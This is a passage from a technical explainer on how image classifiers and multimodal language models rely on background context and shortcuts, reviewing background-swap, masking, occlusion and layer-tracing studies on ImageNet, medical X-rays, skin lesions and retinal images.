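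| 84 pixels, 14% | 74.4% | 50.8% | 62.2% | 23.4% |
| 112 pixels, 25% | 79.8% | 67.4% | 72.4% | 55.9% |

ConvNeXt-Base lost 39 points when the background was changed behind a small object and 12 points when the object was large. This may be the most practical result of these tests, because the same classifier can look robust or fragile depending on how far away the camera was. The pasted rectangles include some of the object's original surroundings, so even the images with another background keep a little of the right context.

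The effect was even stronger when the backgrounds came from classes like volleyball and the objects were mostly dogs. ConvNeXt-Base correctly labelled 83.2% of the largest objects on their own backgrounds and 45.4% on the swapped backgrounds.

### Does modern training reduce the problem?

In *Corner Cases*, a training recipe that erases and mixes parts of the images raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.1% to 80.3%. It also helped with small objects on their own backgrounds. But when the object was in a corner and the background came from another class, the recipe lowered accuracy from 46.6% to 36.4% for the largest objects and from 7.0% to 4.5% for the smallest.

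These results suggest that some of the extra evidence such a network learns to use comes from the context. They can't show which part of the training recipe is responsible, because the two networks differed in several kinds of augmentation.

### Photographs that contain only the cue

All of these tests edit images, and every edit may disturb the classifier. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues avoid this by collecting real photographs that show a typical piece of context without the object. Their dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 classes. The photographs for "hummingbird" show bird feeders and red flowers with no hummingbird, and those for "koala" show eucalyptus and other plants.

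To find the cues, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for patterns in the last layer before the class scores:

1. For each class, find the main ways in which this layer's activity varies between training photographs. One direction might be strong only when a feeder is visible.
2. Starting from a grey image, adjust the pixels to increase that activity. If a feeder appears and no bird, the network has probably learned the feeder as evidence.
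3. Have a person compare this picture with the training photographs that activate the pattern most.
4. Search a collection of 9 million other photographs for ones that activate it strongly, and keep those without the object.

People confirmed 322 such cues in 233 of the 1,000 classes. The bird feeder was fully visible in about 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds, so a network can learn a cue that isn't in most of the photographs.

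Neuhaus and colleagues then compared the probability the classifier gave "hummingbird" on the cue-only photographs with the probability it gave on photographs of hummingbirds. They report the area under the curve (AUC), here the chance that a random hummingbird photograph gets a higher probability than a random cue-only photograph. A classifier that ignores the cue should score close to 1, and one that can't tell the two kinds of photograph apart scores 0.5.

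| Model | Trained only on ImageNet | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 |

With ConvNeXt-L trained only on ImageNet, the cue-only photograph scored higher in about one comparison in five. ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with separate labels for bird feeder, flag and eucalyptus, so a network trained on it should be less likely to treat a feeder as part of a hummingbird. Models trained on billions of captioned images did no better than those pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Some classes, such as flagpole and bookshop, were still strongly affected by such cues.

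Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers had already mislabeled it. Because the dataset consists of hard cases, these scores can't show how often classifiers make such mistakes in ordinary use. The dataset is better suited to comparing models.

They also subtracted the cues' positive contributions from the logits of one ResNet-50, without retraining it. The AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.6 points. Part of that loss came from classes such as balance beam and puck. Cropping often removes these objects from the test images, so the network had been using context to classify those images correctly.

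### Multimodal language models

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) found in *SpurLens* that five multimodal language models, which take images and text and answer in words, also depend on context. These models aren't limited to a fixed list of labels and have learned from far more varied data than ImageNet, which might reduce that dependence.

Hosseini and colleagues also use unedited photographs. The language model GPT-4 suggests cues, which are things that often appear with an object, such as a road for a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranks the photographs by how clearly each cue is visible. The tested model answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about whether the object is present in each photograph at the top and bottom of the ranking. For each class, Hosseini and colleagues report the cue that made the largest difference to the model's answers.

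| Model | Object found, cue visible (COCO) | Object found, no cue (COCO) | False "yes", cue visible (ImageNet) | False "yes", no cue (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 18.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

False "yes" answers were between 10 and 26 times as common when the cue was visible. Qwen3.5, released in 2026, had a smaller gap than the older Qwen2-VL when finding objects in COCO, but it had a larger gap and gave more false answers than Qwen2-VL on the ImageNet photographs.

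Choosing the strongest of up to 32 cues for each class makes the average effect larger than a typical cue's and picks up some chance differences. But a comparison with random rankings suggests that chance alone doesn't explain the gaps. Photographs without the cue may also be harder to classify for other reasons, for example if a fire hydrant in a warehouse is partly hidden. All five models are small or fairly old, so the results don't show how the largest models of 2026 would perform.

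Hosseini and colleagues also removed the object by token dropping. Qwen2-VL then falsely detected the missing object in 50.2% of the Hard ImageNet photographs with the strongest cues and 37.2% of those with the weakest, compared with only 6.6% of completely black images. The 13-point difference between the strongest and weakest cues is evidence that context affects the model's output. The 37.2% is harder to interpret, because the gap left by the dropped tokens may itself be a clue, and the photographs with the weakest cues still contain some context.

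Telling the models to ignore misleading backgrounds didn't solve the problem. With such an instruction, LLaVA found more of the objects in Hard ImageNet, but its rate of false "yes" answers on photographs with a cue and no object rose from 12.5% to 24.6%. Apparently, it had become more likely to answer "yes" in general. A simple classifier trained only on the image-processing part's output also had a gap for nearly every Hard ImageNet class, so the language part can't be the only cause.

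### Why the sizes of the effect differ

These tests measure different things, even when their results are all described as reliance on context. Suppose the right context raises a classifier's accuracy by 8 points, a misleading context lowers it by 5, pasting an object lowers it by 4, and these effects add up.

| Comparison | What it includes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Intact image and object on a plain background | lost help, pasting | 12 points |
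| Intact image and object on a random background | lost help, pasting, misleading evidence | 17 points |
| Matched and random background, both pasted | lost help, misleading evidence | 13 points |

The same classifier has three different "context effects". The loss of 12 to 16 points that Bersch and colleagues found belongs in the first row. The background gap that Xiao and colleagues measured belongs in the last row, although their matched backgrounds restore only part of the benefit of the original backgrounds.

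The number of classes also affects how context-only accuracies compare. An accuracy of 13.3% with 1,000 labels is 133 times the chance level, while the 43.6% of the ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes of ImageNet-9 is about four times the chance level. Broad labels also make context more useful, since a pond may be enough to identify a "bird" but not to tell two kinds of duck apart.

The boundary between object and context isn't always clear either. One cue in Spurious ImageNet is graffiti, which leads classifiers to label walls "freight car". On a real freight car, the graffiti is on the object, so a segmentation mask would hide both, and a test with such masks would count the graffiti's effect as reliance on the object. For "bookshop", the cue is a storefront, which many people would call part of the shop.

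Context can also lower accuracy. *Contemplating Realworld Object Classification* reanalysed ObjectNet, a dataset of household objects in everyday situations that classifiers do badly on. Giving the classifiers the isolated object instead of the whole scene improved their performance by around 20 to 30%. Isolating an object also removes competing objects and may make the object larger in the image, so the improvement isn't purely due to removing the background.

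### When is it an error to use context?

People use context too, and this seems reasonable. Xiao and colleagues note that the background may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted. How much weight the background should get depends on how clear the object is and how often the two appear together.

Suppose that ponds in the training photographs show nine ducks for every goose. A blurred bird on a pond fits "duck" twice as well as "goose". If the two pieces of evidence are independent for each kind of bird, the odds multiply:

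$$\frac{9}{1} \times \frac{2}{1} = \frac{18}{1}$$

The probability of a duck is then 18/19, or about 0.95, and using the pond has made the answer more reliable. If a sharp photograph fits "goose" a thousand times better than "duck", the odds of a duck become 9 to 1,000, a probability below 0.01. A classifier that still outputs "duck" is giving the pond too much weight.

Neuhaus and colleagues found that several classifiers labelled photographs of bees on a bird feeder "hummingbird", although the bees were visible and "bee" is one of ImageNet's classes. They call a cue harmful when it can produce the label without the object. A feeder is therefore a harmful cue if a classifier labels an empty one "hummingbird", but harmless if it only makes the classifier more confident about a hummingbird that is in the picture.

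Training on ImageNet does little to discourage this error. Hummingbird feeders appear only in the training photographs labelled "hummingbird", so within the dataset a feeder perfectly predicts that label.

The same use of context can also be right in one place and wrong in another. If a park has three geese for every duck, the odds that the blurred bird on its pond is a duck are (1/3) × 2, or 2 to 3, which is a probability of 0.40. A classifier that uses the ratio from its training photographs will assign "duck" a probability of 0.95.

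## Does masking expose classifiers that rely on shortcuts?

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. Masking works best when the tester already suspects a particular shortcut and can outline it, and is much less dependable when nobody knows what to look for. Covering the evidence experts use, such as a skin lesion, can show that the images contain other clues, but it often doesn't show what those clues are or whether a given classifier uses them.

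### Planting a shortcut

To check whether a test can detect shortcuts, researchers need a classifier that they know uses one. Adding a watermark to every photograph of one class isn't enough, because the classifier may still rely on the object. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) found this problem in an earlier dataset of dogs and birds whose backgrounds perfectly predicted the label. A network trained on it was highly accurate given either the background or the animal alone. The paper makes a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), which reports that some attribution methods tend to mark features that don't matter.

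Their own procedure makes the object useless as evidence:

1. Take photographs of two similar classes, such as two species of tern.
2. Keep each label with probability $r$ and swap it otherwise. With $r = 0.5$, the labels are random, so the bird no longer predicts them.
3. Add the cue, for instance a watermark, to every photograph that now has the first label.
4. Train a network on the result.

A network that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, which is 50% here. Its chance of reaching 95% on 200 test photographs is less than one in $10^{43}$. A network that reaches 95% must therefore be using the watermark.

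Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks in this way, each with one of five cues: a watermark, blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours or a stripe of noise. About 70 passed 95%. For these, they calculated the share of each map's total attribution that fell in the region where the cue could appear. The share should be close to 100%, but none of the five attribution methods came near that consistently. The best was a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values, which put 69% of its attribution in these regions. A map of random values would have put about 40% there, because the regions covered 40% of the image on average.

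Of the five methods, only LIME hides parts of the image. Zhou and colleagues point out that such a method can easily hide a watermark but can't easily add one. This matters because half of the photographs had no watermark, and the network used that absence to choose the other label.

A sliding patch was not tested. It should expose a classifier that relies on a watermark, because covering the watermark's text makes the photograph look like one from the other class. Reliance on blurred edges would be harder to detect, because a small patch leaves most of the blur visible.

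Zhou and colleagues recommend first trying the method on a network that is sure to use a known cue. For occlusion, this would be a sensible way to choose the patch size and the fill. Success there is only weak reassurance, though, since real classifiers usually combine a shortcut with the object. When Zhou and colleagues raised $r$ so that the bird predicted the label again, most of the maps didn't change in a consistent way.

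### Suspected and unsuspected shortcuts

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the tester doesn't know about the shortcut. In each of three datasets (hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs), they made a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background predict one class.

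The researchers confirmed that a network relied on the cue by adding the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. The spurious score is the share of these images that switched to the cue's class. A network counted as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class. A tester who suspects that a classifier relies on a tag can run the same check, which is more direct than an occlusion map.

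They then compared the maps from both kinds of network using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. These are the results for plain gradient maps and the hospital tag:

| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network with tag visible, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Clean network with tag visible, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
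| Shortcut network and clean network, no tag in the image | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The first two rows are close, so the gradient maps marked the tag almost as clearly when the network did not use it as when it did. On the dogs, they marked it slightly more clearly when the network did not use it. A bright tag on such a map is therefore poor evidence that the network used the tag.

The last row covers the case where the tester doesn't suspect the shortcut and looks only at images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the shortcut in this case. The similarity scores are weak evidence for that, because two separately trained networks can have different gradient maps even if neither uses a shortcut. But the conclusion is hard to avoid, since no map can mark a tag that isn't in the image.

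This study tested only gradient-based attribution methods, so its numbers don't apply to occlusion. Occlusion should raise fewer false alarms, because hiding a tag that the network ignores changes the score only if the mask itself has an effect. But like those methods, it can miss a cue that is absent from the inspected images. If 5% of the images have a tag and the tester inspects 20 at random, there is a 36% chance that none of them has one.

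People also have to draw the right conclusion from the map. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For the shortcut network, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with smoothed gradient maps. Telling participants about possible shortcuts didn't lower the median rating for the maps. The median was 2 only among participants who were told about possible shortcuts and also saw results from TCAV, which measures how much the output depends on a concept the user names in advance.

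*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes another way to score explanations when shortcuts are unsuspected, and argues that some explanations may be effective.

### The whale and the water

Polzounov, Terpugova and colleagues (2016), in *Right whale recognition using convolutional neural networks*, trained a network to recognise 38 individual right whales from 924 photographs. They expected it to use the unique pattern of markings on each whale's head. In an occlusion test, they covered parts of the image with a black patch and tracked the probability the network gave to the correct whale. The important areas on the map they show included water and splashes.

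So on that photograph the output depended partly on the areas around the whale. The splashes may have been a real shortcut, for example if several photographs of one whale were taken on the same day in the same stretch of sea. A much simpler program, which gave each new photograph the label of the training photograph with the most similar pixels, was right 21% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 13% when it used the three most similar photographs, which would be consistent with the collection containing a few near-duplicates.

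Overfitting is at least as likely an explanation as a shortcut. The network labelled about 80% of its training photographs correctly but only 15.3% of the validation photographs, compared with 2.6% for guessing. The network had probably memorised details of particular photographs, including splashes that don't help identify the whale in a new one. A shortcut works on new photographs from the same source, so the splashes may not have been one.

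The black fill is another possible cause. Right whales are mostly dark, so a black square changes white foam much more than it changes the whale's back. Polzounov and colleagues used the map as a sign that the network was badly trained, and the accuracy figures support that interpretation. But the map isn't enough to establish that water was a shortcut. They would need maps from many validation photographs and at least one other fill.

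### Skin images without the lesion

A dermatologist diagnoses melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, by looking at the lesion. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, asked how well a network could do without it. They used 872 images from a teaching atlas and 2,594 from the ISIC Archive, a public collection, and made four versions of each:

| Version | What is black | What still shows about the lesion |
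|---|---|---|
| Traditional | nothing | everything |
| Only Skin | the lesion, in its own outline | shape and size |
| Bounding Box | a rectangle around the lesion | approximate size |
| Bounding Box 70% | a box of at least 250 by 250 pixels in a 299-pixel image | almost nothing |

They trained a separate network on each version, tested it on images with the same kind of mask, and used the AUC to measure how well it told melanomas from harmless lesions. Even the networks trained with the largest boxes scored above 67%, the figure for 157 German dermatologists in another study.

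The comparison with dermatologists is less worrying than it sounds, because they judged a different set of 100 images. The atlas may also be unusually easy, since its cases are teaching examples and a standard checklist based on the lesion's visible features reached an AUC of 91.7% on them. Chance, an AUC of 50%, is a more useful baseline. The networks clearly found information about the diagnosis outside the black boxes.

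The experiment doesn't identify the information the classifier used when the lesion was covered. Bissoto and colleagues list several candidates, including marker ink, ruler marks, gel bubbles, hair and dark corners. Some of the information may still have come from the lesion. Boxes were larger than 250 pixels when needed to cover a lesion, and boxes around off-centre lesions ran over the edge of the image, so the boxes could reveal a lesion's size and position. For the atlas, a segmentation network drew the lesion outlines, and any mistakes could have left part of a lesion uncovered. The surrounding skin may also contain real medical information, such as signs of sun damage, and using that would not be a shortcut in the usual sense.

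Networks trained on the ISIC images performed worse when tested on the atlas, but they still kept a surprising amount of their performance after the lesion was removed. At least some of the clues the networks used therefore seem to exist in both collections. *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset* (2020) later tested masks that preserve the lesion's shape. Its networks did no better than networks given no clinically meaningful information, though the automatic outlines failed partly or completely on a handful of images.

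The main limitation, as with ROAR, is that every network was trained on masked images, so it may use clues that a network trained on intact images would ignore. These results are therefore evidence about the datasets, but they only suggest that classifiers trained on the intact images might rely on shortcuts.

### X-rays without the lungs

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) closed this gap in *Mask of truth* by also testing networks trained on intact images. They used 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest collection and five diagnoses: pneumonia, an enlarged heart, a partly collapsed lung, air around the lung and fluid around the lung. Like Bissoto and colleagues, they blacked out the exact outline of the lungs or a rectangle around them. They also made the opposite images, which showed only the lungs or only the rectangle. They trained networks on the intact images and on each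 of the four masked versions, then tested every network on all five.

The networks trained and tested on images with the rectangle around the lungs removed had an AUC of at least 0.74 for every diagnosis. Part of this performance could come from patient characteristics visible in the images, so Sourget and colleagues also fitted a simple model to predict the diagnoses from the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. That model had an AUC of 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.77 for an enlarged heart. For pneumonia, at least, the masked images contained useful information beyond these three variables.

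For all five diagnoses, the networks trained on intact images did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs. When only the area inside the exact lung outlines was visible, they were close to chance or below it for pneumonia, collapsed lungs and fluid. When Sourget and colleagues widened the black area around the lungs, the AUC for pneumonia stayed above chance until the whole image was black.

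This is good evidence that these networks used something outside the lungs, because the same networks were tested with and without them. It doesn't show that they ignored the lungs, since an image of two lungs on a black background is very unlike an X-ray, and the mask alone may have ruined the output. Results improved a lot when the rectangle around the lungs was visible, which could mean that the networks needed the area beside the lungs or that a rectangular mask disrupted their output less.

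Some of the evidence outside the lungs is also legitimate. The heart lies between the lungs, so a mask that follows the lungs leaves it visible, and fluid around a lung can show beyond the mask's edge. Sourget and colleagues tested how much a doctor could still see by giving masked images to a radiology resident with five years of experience. In the images without lungs, the resident found only 2 of 35 cases, one of which was an enlarged heart that the mask hadn't covered. The resident also struggled with some intact images, partly because they didn't show the direction of the X-ray beam, so the masks removed somewhat less evidence than this result suggests.

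Sourget and colleagues looked for the clues the networks used by running SHAP, a program for estimating Shapley values, which hid groups of pixels in 1,000 combinations. For an enlarged heart, SHAP marked the heart and, in patients who had one, the pacemaker. A pacemaker doesn't enlarge the heart, but people with heart disease are more likely to have one, so masking did reveal a shortcut that a person could recognise. In images without lungs, however, SHAP marked areas at the edge, and the researchers could see no reason why.

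If the clues are peculiar to PadChest, they should not work on X-rays from elsewhere. On 22,004 images from another collection, networks trained on images with the lungs masked had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for networks trained on intact images. This fits with shortcuts specific to PadChest, but the test images were all intact, so the networks trained on masked images were tested on an unfamiliar kind of input. Networks trained on only the lungs also did poorly.

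According to Sourget and colleagues, an earlier study by Haynes and colleagues similarly found that COVID-19 classifiers could tell healthy from unhealthy chest X-rays even when the images did not show the lungs.

### A shortcut inside the object

Sourget and colleagues repeated their experiment on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. The task was to detect glaucoma, which doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested on matching images gave the results one would hope for:

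| Visible part | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except a rectangle around the disc | 0.44 |

By this test, classification depends on the disc and hardly at all on its surroundings. But doctors look for glaucoma by comparing the disc with the pale cup at its centre, and the size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease. Sourget and colleagues therefore enlarged the masks in only one group at a time, either healthy or glaucoma. For the network trained on the disc alone, the AUC rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement, so the network appeared to separate the images by the size of the visible area.

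Enlarging the opening also uncovers a ring of tissue around the disc, which may explain part of the jump. Even so, the result shows how any test that compares object with context can miss a shortcut that is a property of the object itself, because hiding the object lowers the score just as it would for a sound classifier. To detect such a shortcut, the tester has to change the suspected property and leave the rest of the object alone.

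### Where a cue goes inside the network

Wang and Lu traced shortcuts through the layers of a network, using two standard datasets. In Waterbirds, the background, land or water, usually matches the type of bird. UrbanCars has two shortcuts, the scene and a second object that often appears with one type of car. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way clearly relied on these shortcuts. Averaged over a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, accuracy on Waterbirds was 96.8%, but only 75.8% for the worst combination of bird and background. On UrbanCars, the figures were 94.7% and 47.7%.

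The layer-by-layer test needs two copies of an image, one with the cue and one without:

1. Run both copies through the network and save the output of every layer.
2. Choose a layer. In the run with the cue, replace the values at the cue's position with those from the run without it.
3. Compute the remaining layers and record the logit for the originally predicted class.
4. Return to the intact runs and repeat with the next layer.

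The first measure, withdrawability, is the share of the cue's effect that this replacement removes at layer $l$:

$$W_l = \frac{z(\text{cue}) - z_l(\text{replaced})}{z(\text{cue}) - z(\text{no cue})}$$

Suppose the "waterbird" logit is 8 with a water background and 5 with a neutral one. If replacing the background's values in an early layer lowers the logit to 5.3, then $W_l = 2.7/3 = 0.9$. If the same replacement in a late layer lowers it only to 7.4, then $W_l = 0.6/3 = 0.2$.

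The second measure, locality, is the share of the difference between the two runs that is still at the cue's position:

$$L_l = \frac{\sum_{u \in \text{cue}} a_l(u)}{\sum_u a_l(u)}$$

Here $a_l(u)$ is the size of the difference at position $u$. If the differences add up to 6 at the background's positions and 4 at the bird's, locality is 0.6.

In most images, locality fell first and withdrawability later. Wang and Lu call the point where withdrawability drops and stays low "lock-in":

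| Dataset | Network | Locality fell first | Stable lock-in | Median depth of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 61% of the layers |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 57% |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 66% |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 62% |

Information spreads between parts of an image as it passes through a network's layers. In a convolutional network with 3-by-3 filters, a cell in the first layer depends on an area 3 pixels wide. This width grows to 5 pixels in the second layer and 21 in the tenth, and it grows faster when layers shrink the grid. A deep cell in the middle of the bird can therefore contain information about the water next to it. In a vision transformer, attention can carry information from any square to any other in a single layer.

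Some loss of control is unavoidable in ViT-B/16, because its image tokens no longer affect the logits after the last layer. The important finding is how early withdrawability falls, which depends partly on the threshold Wang and Lu chose. These results come from a single preprint, and other researchers would need to replicate them before anyone relies on the exact depths.

The preprint's title describes classifiers that keep using cues "after they are removed", but the cues are removed partway through the network, when other positions already hold traces of them. An occlusion test hides the pixels before the first layer, so their content cannot spread. The result is more of a problem for maps made from deep layers, such as Grad-CAM, which match each cell to a place in the photograph. A bright area over the bird on such a map could be partly due to the water.
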